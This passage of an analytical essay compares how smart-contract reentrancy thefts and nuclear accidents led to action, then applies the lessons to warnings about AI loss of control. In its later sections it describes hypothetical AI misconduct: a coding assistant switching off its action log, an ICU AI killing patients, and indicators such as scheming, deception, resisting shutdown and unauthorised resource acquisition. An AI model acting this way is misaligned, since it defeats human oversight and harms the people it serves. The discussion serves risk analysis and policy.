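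Some of these scores need explaining. The DAO's members were warned about a flaw in the wrong function and saw it demonstrated only on another project's code. The DAO gets a "no" for authority because Slock.it could write a repair but only a vote could install it. Markopolos had extensive evidence, but the SEC's staff treated him as a bounty hunter, so his credibility score reflects their opinion of him, not his merits. Equifax's notice named the software precisely, but nobody could tell from it which of the company's servers were affected.

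Kaminsky's warning and PHP's second one led to a proper repair, and they were the only two of the seven in which a demonstration reached somebody who could order the work. No single feature separates them from the five that failed. Among the failures, Equifax had a demonstration, the SEC and the central bankers at Jackson Hole had the authority to act, and four of the five warnings came from a credible source. Having a fix available mattered less than one might expect. PHP's team had none in August 2026 and wrote one in 71 days, while Equifax had one from the start and still failed.

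This pattern is plausible, but the table can't prove it. The table covers only seven warnings, and its seven features make 21 possible pairs. If coin tosses decided every entry, there would be about one chance in five that some pair of features appeared together in both successes and in none of the failures. The people who assigned the scores also knew how each case ended. Changing Equifax's score for naming the system to "partly" would be easy to defend, and demonstration and naming the system would then separate the successes from the failures just as well.

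The trials support demonstrations less than the table does. In 2017, a Dutch team tested a demonstration on the operators of badly configured nameservers, the machines that answer DNS queries. Some operators got a standard email, and others got one with a link to a website where they could watch the flaw work on their own server. The emails with the link did no better than the standard ones, and few operators tried the demonstration. A stranger sending an email has to persuade the reader to click before demonstrating anything, whereas Kaminsky was explaining his attack to experts who had already agreed to listen.

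The two PHP warnings are the table's best evidence that demonstrations help, because they involved the same team and the same underlying flaw. But Calif and OpenAI reported working attacks on the same day, so the team learned both that the flaw could be exploited and that other people were finding it. Either fact alone might have been enough to make it a top priority.

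## Whether action after an incident lasts

People who complain that communities act only after incidents assume that communities do act then. PHP's team fixed its flaw after seeing a working attack, but one fix doesn't mean that people who write other programs will change their habits, or keep the new ones once the fright wears off. Reentrancy is a good test because Ethereum's programmers have had ten years to learn from The DAO.

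### What programmers changed after The DAO

Developers learned the rule that Slock.it broke, which beginners now know as "checks, effects, interactions". A contract should check the request, change its own records, and only then interact with anything outside itself. Many contracts also set a lock when a call arrives and clear it when the call ends, so that a second call in between fails. Zealynx's *OWASP Smart Contract Top 10 2026*, a guide from a firm that audits contracts, describes the most popular lock as near-universal. Sirer recalled in 2026 that audits also became standard practice after the theft, and that whole companies grew up to do them.

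Tools for finding flaws improved most against reentrancy, which had already caused harm. *Smart Contract and DeFi Security Tools* (Chaliasos, Charalambous and colleagues, 2023) tested five automatic checkers on the code behind 127 large attacks. The checkers could have prevented 11 of the attacks, all involving reentrancy. They missed another 21 attacks that involved kinds of flaw they were supposed to cover. Some of the checkers were free and several years old by the time of the later thefts, so a few victims could probably have avoided their losses by running one and trusting the result.

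Neither the rule nor the lock is enough if a programmer applies it to one function at a time. *Open-World Assertion Checking for Smart Contracts via Game Semantics* (2025) describes a test of The DAO's code with a lock on only the split function. In about two minutes, the paper's checker found another attack, in which the thief's contract calls the fund's transfer function in the middle of a split. The checker found no attack once the researchers had also moved the payment to the end. But *Tridirectional Discriminating-Power Formal Verification of Smart Contract Reentrancy Defense* (2026) explains that even when the steps inside one function are in the correct order, there can still be a gap between two functions that share the same records.

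### The ten-million-dollar limit

Buterin advised programmers to keep less than about $10 million in a contract, except for tokens that the community could restore by changing the ledger's rules. He meant the limit to apply "at least until the community gains more experience" or has better tools.

The limit lasted 13 months at most. In July 2017 a thief took about 153,000 ether, then worth some $30 million, from three wallets that ran on code by the company Parity. The largest had held about 82,000 ether, or roughly $16 million, which was above the limit. That much ether would have been worth less than $1 million in the week after The DAO theft, so a limit in dollars was hard to keep as the price rose. By December 2021, according to Chaliasos and colleagues, people had put $180 billion into decentralised finance (DeFi), meaning lending, trading and similar services run by smart contracts.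 Keeping to the limit would have required at least 18,000 separate contracts, and if those had shared the same code, a thief who could rob one could have robbed them all.

Exceeding the limit did not clearly defy Buterin, because he had set no test for when the community would have enough experience to lift it. Anyone who wanted to hold more money could say that things had improved, and in some ways they had. The people who would have had to turn deposits away also earned fees on them, while depositors bore most of the losses.

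### Later thefts by reentrancy

Two days after the DAO theft, Buterin (2016), in *Thinking About Smart Contract Security*, predicted more bugs. He considered banning reentrancy outright but decided that a ban would probably create new surprises. He also worried about an exchange that trades any coin, including coins whose code a stranger wrote. Moving such a coin means running the stranger's code, which could call back into the exchange. He suggested that programming tools warn about this unless the exchange had a lock.

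| Date | Victim | Loss before any recovery | Earlier warning | Old flaw or new variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Lendf.Me | $25 million | Published attack on Uniswap, 2019 | Old flaw, new kind of coin |
| August 2021 | Cream Finance | $19 million | The Lendf.Me theft | Repeat |
| April 2022 | Rari Capital | $80 million | Thefts from two similar lenders in March | Repeat, using a second function |
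| February 2023 | dForce | $3.6 million | Auditors' findings, 2022 | New variant |
| July 2023 | Curve | $70 million | A 2021 repair whose importance nobody noticed | Broken lock |
| July 2025 | GMX | $42 million | General advice only | Lock that covered too little |
| 2026 | Solv Protocol | $2.7 million | Similar thefts since 2020 | Repeat |

Lendf.Me was a lending service that accepted a coin of the type Buterin had described, which alerts its owner's contract before it moves. Suppose a thief has 100 coins on deposit and adds one more. The service reads the old balance, calculates a new balance of 101, and starts the transfer. The coin alerts the thief's contract, which immediately withdraws all 100 coins. The service then completes the deposit and records a balance of 101.

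In early 2019, auditors warned Uniswap, a large exchange, about the danger of such coins, and the security firm OpenZeppelin published a working attack that July. In April 2020 a thief used it on Uniswap, and within a day someone used much the same attack on Lendf.Me. *ML Study of MaliciousTransactions in Ethereum* (2024) puts the combined loss at $25 million. Nearly all of Lendf.Me's money came back within days, after the thief left identifying clues.

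Lendf.Me, Cream Finance and Rari Capital had all copied code from Compound, another lending service. That code moved money before it finished updating its records. Compound was protected because it accepted only ordinary coins and, when it paid out ether, gave the recipient's code too little computing allowance to call back. The copies dropped these precautions. Cream lost its money through a coin that alerts its recipient, as Lendf.Me had 16 months earlier. Rari had changed how it sent ether, so a borrower could call back and withdraw the collateral before the loan was recorded.

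In the variant used against dForce, the contract with the odd behaviour loses nothing. Suppose a pool holds 1,000 ether and 1,000 of another coin of equal value, and has issued 2,000 shares, so each share is worth 1 ether. A member cashes in 1,000 shares. The pool cancels them and sends 500 ether, which runs the member's code, before it sends 500 of the other coin. At that moment the pool holds 1,500 coins against 1,000 shares, so it reports a price of 1.5 ether per share. If the member's code now borrows from a lending service that uses the pool's price, the service will lend 50% more than it should. Programmers call this read-only reentrancy because the thief only needs another contract to read the price at the wrong time.

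The audit firm ChainSecurity found the problem in 2022, privately told the lending services it knew to be at risk, and published the details that October. Four months later, dForce lost its $3.6 million to a thief who misled it about the price of shares in a pool. *A Comprehensive Study of Exploitable Patterns in Smart Contracts* (2025) wrongly describes the theft as ordinary repeated withdrawals. Sentiment, Sturdy Finance and Conic Finance then lost a total of about $5 million to the same trick by the end of July 2023. dForce was also the company behind Lendf.Me, so it had already been through one of the best-known reentrancy thefts and was still vulnerable to another kind.

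Curve's pools had locks and were written in Vyper, a language for smart contracts. Three versions of Vyper's compiler, which turns the written code into what the ledger runs, gave each function its own lock when several functions should have shared one. Vyper's maintainers corrected this in late 2021 without realising that contracts already on the ledger were exposed. *Blockchain Attacks and Defenses* (2026) puts the loss at more than $70 million, though much of it was later recovered.

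GMX, an exchange for trading with borrowed money, also had a lock, but it protected only one contract, and the thief called back into another. Hacken (2025) reports that the thief returned about 90% of the money after negotiating a reward. Solv Protocol's loss is closer to Cream's. Transferring its tokens triggered a callback to the recipient, which the thief used to create the same holdings twice. In March 2026, in its account of another theft, the security firm BlockSec was still telling programmers to follow the checks-effects-interactions pattern and to lock their callbacks.

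If Lendf.Me counts as a repeat, about $127 million of the $242 million in the table was taken through the old flaw, and the rest through variants that the standard advice didn't cover or tools that failed to apply it. These are well-known cases, not a representative sample, so the split is only a rough guide.

### Reentrancy's share of the losses

Beyer (2026), in *The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security*, classified 218 thefts between January 2022 and March 2026, with total losses of $7.76 billion.

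| Cause | Thefts | Share of money lost |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen private keys | 45 | 24.4% |
| Phishing and other deception | 12 | 19.5% |
| Faulty access controls | 30 | 12.8% |
| Manipulated prices | 43 | 8.6% |
| Attacks on bridges between blockchains | 4 | 7.6% |
| Reentrancy | 14 | 3.3% |

The theft of $1.44 billion from the exchange Bybit in 2025 accounts for most of the phishing total. Without it, reentrancy's share would rise to only about 4%. Reentrancy attacks took $256 million, or about $60 million a year, which is roughly one DAO theft every year. Other counts show a similar share but many more cases, probably because Beyer's source covers mainly the larger thefts. GBHackers (2025) lists 15 reentrancy attacks in 2024 alone, which took $35.7 million, or 2.5% of that year's losses.

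More recent figures are consistent with this. CertiK's *Hack3D* (2026) attributes $444.5 million of losses in the first half of 2026 to compromised wallets and $366.3 million to phishing, compared with $151.6 million for all flaws in code. Code flaws caused 204 of the 344 incidents, and more of these flaws than before were in contracts over a year old. OWASP, a non-profit that ranks software weaknesses, moved reentrancy from fifth to eighth in its 2026 list.

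A small share could mean that programmers have dealt with the flaw or that thieves have found easier ways in, and it is probably some of each. The prevention paradox makes the two hard to separate here as well, because nobody knows how many contracts would have lost money without a lock.

### The exact pattern and the wider cause

Programmers could have drawn at least three lessons from The DAO. The narrowest was to set a member's balance to zero before paying them. A broader one was that when a program calls outside code, that code may call back into the program through a different function. The broadest was that a program that holds a great deal of money, pays out instantly and can't be stopped can turn any mistake, in code or elsewhere, into a total loss. Programmers adopted the first lesson almost completely and the second in part. They mostly haven't acted on the third, which would mean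 giving up money, speed or control.

The loss at KelpDAO in April 2026 belongs to that third kind. According to Unchained (2026), attackers took $292 million by forging a message between two blockchains, in a system that required only one verifier's approval. OpenZeppelin points out that every contract worked exactly as designed, and that audits look for reentrancy but would not normally examine this kind of configuration. The thieves then borrowed against the stolen tokens from Aave, the largest DeFi lender. Aave's own code had not failed, but its depositors withdrew about $9 billion within days (Bloomberg, *Crypto Hack Sparks $9 Billion Outflows From Top DeFi Lender*, 2026), which is 900 times Buterin's limit.

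That spring a developer quoted in Gizmodo's *Crypto Security Pioneer* called for delays before changes take effect, limits on new assets and councils that could halt a system. Buterin had recommended waiting periods ten years earlier, in June 2016, but people were still arguing for them as if the idea were new.

A repair can also introduce a new flaw. Euler Finance, a lending service, added a function to fix a small problem but left out a check on whether an account could still cover its debts. In March 2023, a thief used the function to take $197 million. Zealynx notes that the auditor who approved the change was also Euler's insurer, so it missed the flaw despite having its own money at stake.

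People have good reasons to adopt the narrow lesson. It costs little to apply, a machine can check it, and an auditor can put it in a report and charge for it. A limit on deposits has none of these advantages. After a theft, people also want to know what went wrong that time, which is a different question from what is likely to go wrong next.

### Windows for changing policy

Political scientists have studied the same pattern in governments. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), John Kingdon drew on 247 interviews with officials, lobbyists and others in Washington to explain why Congress suddenly takes up a subject it has ignored for years. He described three largely separate streams. People notice problems, specialists work on solutions, and politics changes with elections and the public mood. When the three come together, a "policy window" opens briefly, and someone, whom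 Kingdon called a policy entrepreneur, has to be ready to push a solution through before it closes.

On this account, an incident supplies only the problem. When The DAO was robbed, the solution for reentrancy already existed, because Vessenes had published it a week earlier, and nobody had a reason to object to it. Buterin's limit was also available, but the politics were against it because everyone raising money wanted to raise more.

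Thomas Birkland used the term "focusing event" for a sudden, fairly rare harm that the public and officials learn about at the same time, which makes it hard to keep quiet. His *After Disaster* (1997) compares how Congress responded to earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Earthquakes helped to advance policy because an organised group of scientists and engineers had proposals ready. No comparable group existed for hurricanes, and Congress talked mostly about relief. Congress had argued over liability for oil spills for more than a decade before the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in 1989, and it passed a law the following year.

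Birkland's later work was less encouraging about whether people learn from incidents. *Lessons of Disaster* (2006) includes aviation security, where the United States drew a narrow lesson from the 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie. American policy concentrated on explosives, but the hijackers of September 2001 carried small knives, which the rules at the time allowed. In a 2009 article, he argued that many official "lessons learned" reports are "fantasy documents", which officials produce quickly to show that they have responded, whether or not anybody has learned anything.

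### Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

Writers on AI policy have proposed five conditions for a disaster to lead to an international agreement: an existing institution that can bring countries together, a clear cause, harm that crosses borders, governments with aligned interests, and a solution ready to adopt. Nuclear power offers the neatest comparison because three serious accidents had very different results. Some of the scores below are debatable.

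| Condition | Three Mile Island, 1979 | Chernobyl, 1986 | Fukushima, 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing institution | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Clear cause | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Harm across borders | No | Yes | Little |
| Aligned politics | No | Mostly | Partly |
| Ready solution | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| **International result** | No treaty | Two treaties in five months | Voluntary action plan |

At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, a cooling failure and a series of operator mistakes melted part of a reactor's core. Very little radiation escaped, but about 140,000 people left the area. A presidential commission reported on the accident, and the American regulator changed its rules on training and emergency planning. Other governments sent observers and asked for documents, but they saw the accident as an American problem, and international law had no obvious gap for a treaty to fill.

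Chernobyl spread radioactive material over much of Europe, and the Soviet government said nothing until workers at a Swedish power station detected it two days later. By 26 September 1986, five months after the explosion, countries had adopted one treaty on notifying others of an accident and another on sending help. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) could move that fast because both sides in the Cold War were members and its experts had already drafted voluntary guidelines on both subjects in the years after Three Mile Island. The earlier accident therefore contributed to the treaties, although it had led to none by 1985.

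All three accidents had an institution and a clear cause, so neither factor can explain why only Chernobyl produced treaties. Of the factors on the list, harm across borders fits the results best. The Soviet silence, which is not on the list, also fits, because it gave neighbouring countries a grievance that a treaty on notification would address.

Other cases, such as the Covid-19 pandemic, fit less well. Its cause was in dispute and the great powers were at odds, yet governments adopted a binding agreement in 2025. The agreement took more than three years to negotiate and the United States stayed out, so perhaps the conditions affect how quickly and how well countries agree, not whether they do. Five conditions that can each be present or absent make 32 combinations, far more than the half a dozen or so cases in the usual list of precedents. The conditions were also drawn from those cases,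 so testing them requires new cases.

A treaty is also a poor measure of whether action lasts. The two agreements of 1986 dealt with the most embarrassing part of Chernobyl, the failure to warn other countries promptly. A treaty on reactor safety itself came only in 1994, and it relies on countries reviewing one another's reports. The last reactor at Chernobyl kept running until December 2000.

The Three Mile Island accident led to one of the more durable reforms, though not to a treaty. By the end of 1979, American power companies had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which still inspects plants and compares their records. Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about it *Hostages of Each Other* because the companies had seen that an accident at the worst-run plant could shut down everyone's. Each company stood to lose enough from an accident at another company's plant that it was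 worth paying to help prevent one.

The agreement that has lasted best, the Montreal Protocol, followed a scientific discovery rather than a disaster. In 1985 scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, which confirmed that the danger was real before it had done much visible harm to people. Two years later governments signed the protocol, which limited the chemicals responsible. They have since tightened it several times and cut production and use of those chemicals by about 98% from 1990 levels. The chemical industry had resisted regulation for a decade, but DuPont, the largest manufacturer, changed sides once it had substitutes to sell, and then profited from the limits.

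## What each view predicts for warnings about AI

People who warn about advanced AI want the kind of response that produced the Montreal Protocol, but they can't point to anything comparable to the ozone hole. Their main worry is loss of control, in which an AI system does things its operators didn't intend and they can no longer stop or correct it. No known case has come close to catastrophe. The four explanations of late action come from software and finance, but each implies something about who will respond to these warnings, and when.

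### One letter to three companies

Suppose three companies sell coding assistants, which are AI systems that write and run programs. An outside tester works out that assistants trained in the usual way will sometimes switch off the log that records their actions, and warns all three companies.

If companies wait for proof because most warnings come to nothing, the letter will achieve little. Showing each company a recording of its own assistant switching off its log should get that behaviour fixed within weeks, but probably nothing else. If companies fail to act because they bear little of the loss, the recording won't help much either, because the log mainly protects customers and the public. They will act when a large customer threatens to leave or a court makes them pay.

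If warnings get lost, the three companies will respond differently even though they have the same evidence and similar incentives. The company that acts will be the one where the letter reached somebody who could delay a release. If instead we remember only the failures, most letters like this already lead to repairs that nobody hears about.

| If this explanation is right | What moves developers and governments | When | How far they go | What would count against it |
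|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most warnings come to nothing | A demonstration on a system in real use | Soon after the demonstration | They repair the failure they saw | Expensive action on argument alone, or none after a convincing demonstration |
| Those warned don't bear the loss | Liability, lost customers or votes, binding rules | When the cost reaches them | As far as the penalty makes worthwhile | Expensive action that protects only outsiders |
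| Warnings get lost | A named person with the power to stop a release | When the warning reaches that person | It varies between similar organisations | Similar organisations acting alike whatever their procedures |
| We remember only the failures | Ordinary warnings | Usually before any harm | Roughly in proportion to the risk | A full list of warnings in which most of the serious ones led nowhere |

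A public demonstration is a poor test of why a company acts, because it both persuades the company that the failure is real and embarrasses it in front of customers. A private demonstration would avoid that embarrassment. If a company repairs a failure that only its own staff know about, it probably does so because it believes the evidence.

### Four positions on warning shots

Much of the debate about AI assumes that warnings will fail and asks whether a warning shot would succeed. A warning shot is an AI event that shows a much larger future danger without itself being a catastrophe.

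The hopeful view is that an incident would make cooperation possible. Chatham House (2026), a British think tank, argues that lasting systems of governance seldom come from foresight alone and more often follow a systemic failure. Its examples are the treaties after Chernobyl, the banking rules after the crisis of 2007–08, and the stronger national cyber authorities after the WannaCry ransomware attacks of 2017. Such shocks change how much political leaders value cooperation. Chatham House accepts that not every crisis produces new rules. People who share its view want to prepare for the ones that might, with draft agreements, systems for reporting incidents, and officials in different countries who already know whom to call.

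Chatham House started from existing rules, just as the journalist started from thefts, so we can't tell from its examples how often a crisis leads to rules.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want to halt work on superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), expect people to misread a warning shot or respond to it badly. In *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that an AI able to defeat humanity would not make a clumsy attempt first. Any disaster that people survive would therefore come from a weaker system, and people could easily draw the wrong lesson from it. For example, if a terrorist used AI to design a plague, AI companies might say that the world urgently needed a better AI to defend against plagues.

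Yudkowsky and Soares use COVID-19 as their precedent. Biosecurity experts had worried for years about leaks from laboratories that make viruses more dangerous to study them. After the pandemic, experts could not rule out that such a leak had caused it. Yudkowsky and Soares think even a remote chance of that should have been enough to end the riskiest research, yet in August 2025 it was continuing largely unrestricted around the world. But they think prepared people can make use of a loosely related event. For example, some American officials who already wanted to overthrow the government of Iraq used the attacks of September 2001 as an opportunity to do so.

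Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, argues in *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry* (2025) that a warning shot works only on people who already know what such an event would mean, can recognise it quickly and can see what to do next. To show how confusing a real event would be, she imagines an AI running intensive care machines that decides its patients would be better off dead and kills several thousand of them. The news comes out one hospital at a time. One hospital blames a power cut and another a bad software update, and lawyers offer whatever explanation suits their clients. By the time investigators find the cause, most people have made up their minds or lost interest.

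A comment below her essay quotes Gwern, the LessWrong contributor who had wanted the site to delete old messages. Gwern objects that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". Because nothing terrible happened, some people see a narrow escape and others see evidence that the danger was exaggerated. An AI's early attempts at deception will also tend to look incompetent, and people will find them funny.

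Elmore and Chatham House disagree about how likely an incident is to help, but both conclude that the work has to be done before one happens. Some other campaigners think that no incident is needed. They say concern about AI has been growing for more than fifteen years, and very fast since the start of 2026. They argue that job losses might turn voters against AI even if no system ever escapes control, and that politicians would treat AI like a hostile power if they understood that a single failure could kill them too. They also point out that governments understood how destructive nuclear weapons would be before anyone had detonated one.

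That is an awkward precedent, because the governments that understood this first went on to build nuclear weapons. After the Second World War, the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted complete disarmament, but neither disarmed.

### Smoke under the door

The bleakest position is an older one, from Yudkowsky (2017). In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, he argued that no event will make it socially safe to be alarmed before it is too late. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do any intellectual work a person can.

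Yudkowsky began with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. A student alone reported it 75% of the time. A student sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke reported it only 10% of the time, and in five of eight groups of three real students, nobody did. If each of the three had been as likely to report it as a student alone, all three would have stayed silent less than 2% of the time. Yudkowsky concluded that people were afraid of looking foolish and took one another's calm as reassurance. On this account, a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke, but it gets people out because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it.

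Yudkowsky argued that AI will give only ambiguous warnings, because people can always explain away a sign of progress. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, observers mostly concluded that chess was easier for machines than they had thought. He argued that experts are no better at judging how close an advance is. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he ran one. At a conference, Yudkowsky asked a panel of well-known AI researchers to name the least impressive thing they were sure AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them offered tentative answers.

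Yudkowsky's argument concerns C, the cost of acting in the decision rule. Part of that cost is embarrassment, which falls on whoever speaks first. Better evidence raises p but may not reduce the embarrassment. If he is right, a statement signed by hundreds of experts on the same day should prompt more action than the same experts speaking one at a time.

Grace (2021), writing for the research group AI Impacts, replied that even fire alarms don't work like this. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people sitting with calm actors stayed where they were even though an alarm was sounding. A 1979 fire at a Woolworths store in Britain killed ten people, all in the restaurant, where some customers had reportedly wanted to finish their meals. Grace thinks people respond to most dangers, including fires, as evidence slowly accumulates, they discuss it, and a few individuals risk looking silly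 early on. She thinks fear of embarrassment slows this process but doesn't stop it.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Beyond fire alarms* agreed that few risks come with a natural alarm, but thought this made matters worse. They reasoned that somebody has to pay to build a mechanism that alerts everyone at once, and nobody has done so for most risks.

Grace's account allows for substantial action before any disaster, while Yudkowsky's implies that the argument will sound much the same until near the end. The events of 2026 partly test both accounts.

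### Why a race can survive a warning shot

Even a warning shot that everyone understood might not slow AI companies down. David Tan, a finance researcher, gives a reason for this, which strengthens the view that those who are warned don't bear the loss. His *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two rivals racing to build AGI. The first to deploy it takes nearly the whole prize, but both suffer the disaster if the system is unsafe.

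Suppose the prize is worth 100, building the system costs 10, the system has an 80% chance of being safe, and a disaster would cost each side 400.

- Going first is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 400 − 10 = −10.
- Waiting while the rival goes first is worth −0.2 × 400 = −80, since the side that waits gets no prize and suffers the same disaster.

Both sides would rather that nobody built the AI, but each would also rather go first than second. Suppose a warning shot convinces both that a disaster would be worth −1,000. Going first is then worth −130 and waiting is worth −200. Going first is still better by 70, as it was before the warning, because the warning lowers both values by the same amount.

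A warning shot that made both sides less confident would help a little. If each put the chance of a safe system at 50%, the advantage of going first would shrink to 40, and at 10% it would vanish. But a warning shot could also speed up the race by making a disaster seem worse. If each side thinks its own system is 80% likely to be safe and its rival's only 60%, raising the harm from a disaster by 100 adds 20 to the advantage of going first.

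Tan concludes that a warning shot will work only if it leads governments to change the payoffs. They could require a developer to deposit money, which it would forfeit if it released a system without an independent safety certificate. The deposit would have to be twice one side's loss from the disaster to make the developer as careful as society would want. Tan admits that nobody could deposit that much against global ruin, though it might be possible for smaller disasters. Alternatively, the rivals could agree to share the prize, and in the example the runner-up would need about 47% of it.

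This result holds only if your rival goes ahead whatever you do. If your waiting leads your rival to wait too, waiting is worth 0, which is better than −10. Tan cites a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which restraint is stable if the two sides choose before the race starts and the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of going first. Timing may therefore matter more than severity. A modest scare that frightened both sides early, and let each see the other's fear, could do more to encourage restraint than a terrible one in the last months of a race.

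### Where the comparison with security breaks

AI companies are software companies, and the earlier cases are a good guide for harms of a familiar size. An assistant that leaks a customer's files is much like any other program that leaks files. Testers can often demonstrate the failure safely on an isolated copy, the company receives more reports than it can check, and most of the harm falls on the customer. Loss of control of a very capable system differs in several ways.

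| | Reentrancy in a smart contract | Loss of control of a very capable AI |
|---|---|---|
| Can the victims recover? | Often, at least in part | Perhaps not |
| Does this type of failure have a track record? | Many thefts since 2016 | Laboratory results and small incidents |
| Is there a fix? | Yes, a reordered function or a lock | Training that makes bad behaviour rarer |
| Can anyone identify the cause? | Usually within days, from a public ledger | Often not |
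| Who bears the loss? | Mostly depositors | Everyone, including the developer |

Without a track record, nobody can presume that a new kind of failure is dangerous, the way Mozilla's developers presume that crashes are. A new kind of failure is also harder to repair. *Security Mindset*, whose author has attacked and defended computer systems for a living since 2000, describes a client that failed the same test every year. The flaw let an attacker plant a script in a web page, and each year the client blocked the scripts from the last test instead of changing how its pages handled text. The industry needed many examples before it understood the right repair. Even then, the author found lasting solutions for only about 80% of the flaws in web applications. People working on AI may not get several serious examples of each kind of failure to learn from.

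AI companies have plenty of small failures to study, but nobody knows whether a system too weak to do much damage fails in the same way as one that could do a great deal. By contrast, The DAO's code was identical in a private copy and on the ledger, so a test on the copy proved how the code on the ledger would behave.

Yudkowsky and Soares put most weight on finding the cause. After a fire killed three astronauts in Apollo 1 in 1967, engineers traced it to a probable source, a worn wire near a leaky coolant pipe in a cabin full of pure oxygen. NASA rebuilt the spacecraft, and six of the next seven crews it sent to land on the moon did so. If Anyone Builds It argues that when an AI misbehaves, its developer retrains it until the behaviour is rare, without being able to say what went wrong inside. But knowing the cause isn't enough, since PHP's team understood its flaw in 2024 and left it open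 for two years.

For ordinary harm, s is low because the company responsible bears little of the loss. *Security Mindset* gives the example of the retailer TJX, which paid millions in fines after one of the largest thefts of customer data in history, but whose share price soon recovered. For a catastrophe, s is high because the developers would suffer with everyone else. This ought to make them careful, but in Tan's model it doesn't, because each developer considers only the part of the loss that its own decision can prevent.

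### When the loss cannot be recovered

Waiting for proof works when a community survives its losses and learns from them. Someone with a 1% chance each year of a $2 million loss loses $20,000 a year on average and can do so indefinitely. But if a society has a 1% chance each year of a loss it can't recover from, it has about a 40% chance of suffering one within fifty years.

The society also cannot learn p by watching. Even if the yearly risk is 1%, there is a 90% chance of ten years without an incident. Someone who initially thought a 1% yearly risk and zero risk were equally likely should, after those ten years, still put the chance that the risk is real at about 47%.

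Waiting for a demonstration also assumes that the demonstration comes first. Let q be the chance that, if the danger is real, somebody demonstrates it clearly enough and early enough for the precautions to work. Counting everyone's losses, so that s is 1, precautions now are cheaper than waiting when

p × (1 − q) × L > (1 − p × q) × C

Suppose p is 1%, q is 90% and the precautions cost $10 billion.

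| Loss if the disaster happens | Average cost of acting now | Average cost of waiting for a demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | $10 billion | $1.1 billion |
| $10 trillion | $10 billion | $10.1 billion |
| $100 trillion | $10 billion | $100.1 billion |

Waiting is much the better policy in the first row, but in the last row it leads to ten times the losses of acting early, even though nine in ten real dangers give warning in time. If that share, q, were 99.9%, waiting would lead to smaller losses in all three rows. People who argue about warning shots are therefore arguing about q, and Yudkowsky's claim that there will be no fire alarm amounts to saying that q is close to zero.

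Tan adds that deploying a system too early could do permanent harm, whereas the world can later make up the growth it loses if developers deploy too late. This is mostly right, but delay can also cause permanent losses, because people may die of diseases that the system would have helped to cure.

Governments can act now without stopping AI development now. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) argues that they may lose any ability to restrain AI, for example because the necessary hardware has spread too widely or somebody has released a catastrophically dangerous model. Since this could happen without anyone recognising it, Barnett recommends that governments take steps now that would let them restrain AI later. He expects these steps to cost relatively little, which makes them the easiest to justify under the rule.

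### The reply that this proves too much

If L is infinite, then p × s × L exceeds any cost, however small p is, and the rule requires acting on every warning about the end of the world, even a stranger's claim that a certain brand of toaster will destroy humanity. The rule can also require contradictory actions. Suppose one person warns that building advanced AI will kill everyone, and another warns that without it we will have no defence against a plague that kills everyone. Both losses are infinite, so the rule requires us both to build it and not to build it.

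The AI researcher Oren Etzioni has compared the case for worrying about superintelligence to Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century argument that even a slight chance of an infinite reward justifies believing in God. He proposed watching instead for "canaries", developments that would show human-level AI was getting close. A response on the Effective Altruism Forum, *New article from Oren Etzioni*, pointed out that his position assumes the risk is tiny and that there will be ample time between these developments and the arrival of a dangerous system. The comparison to Pascal's wager doesn't fit people who put the risk at several per cent, and those who expect little time after the canaries would need to act before they appear.

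It is sensible to treat L as very large but finite, and to require some evidence for p. A warning needs a mechanism that people can examine, partial demonstrations, or a credible source with something to lose. The toaster warning has none of these. Such evidence wouldn't pass a strict proof-of-concept rule, but it is enough to distinguish a 1% risk from a one-in-a-billion risk.

According to *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026), Britain's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or whose estimated probability is below 1 in 100,000 a year. The probability threshold is a reasonable way to exclude far-fetched warnings, although a risk of killing everyone in Britain that fell just below it would still mean about 690 expected deaths a year. The two-year limit is harder to defend. By Mosca's reasoning about encryption,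 a danger five years away is already urgent if the precautions take six years, but this limit would exclude the warning for another three years.

### A scale of warning levels

In February 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, proposed a way to act on partial evidence. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, borrow a method called indications and warning, which American intelligence agencies developed during the Cold War to spot preparations for an attack. An indicator is something to watch for, such as an AI that resists shutdown. An indication is evidence that it has happened, in a laboratory or in real use. They chose seven indicators:

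- **Scheming:** pursuing a hidden goal while appearing to follow instructions.
- **Manipulation:** finding and exploiting vulnerable people.
- **Deception:** creating false beliefs, by lying or by leaving things out.
- **Self-preservation:** resisting shutdown, correction or replacement.
- **Unauthorised resource acquisition:** getting access, permissions or human help that nobody approved.
- **Goal misgeneralisation:** learning a goal that only looks right in training. One game-playing program appeared to have learned to collect a coin, but when researchers moved the coin it ignored it and ran to the end of the level as usual.
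- **Drift:** gradually losing safe behaviour through updates and use.

They then define six levels of warning.

| Level | What observers have seen |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indications anywhere |
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies finding the same indicator |
| 3 | Consistent patterns across several products or uses, or two indicators together |
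| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, deliberate concealment, measurable harm |
| 5 | Controls have failed, corrections don't work, and harm is happening at scale |

They argue that even a 5% chance of the worst case should be enough to make loss of control a national security priority. They don't say the chance is 5%, but a chance that size would be far too high for this to be a Pascal's wager. They take no formal position on which level the world has reached.

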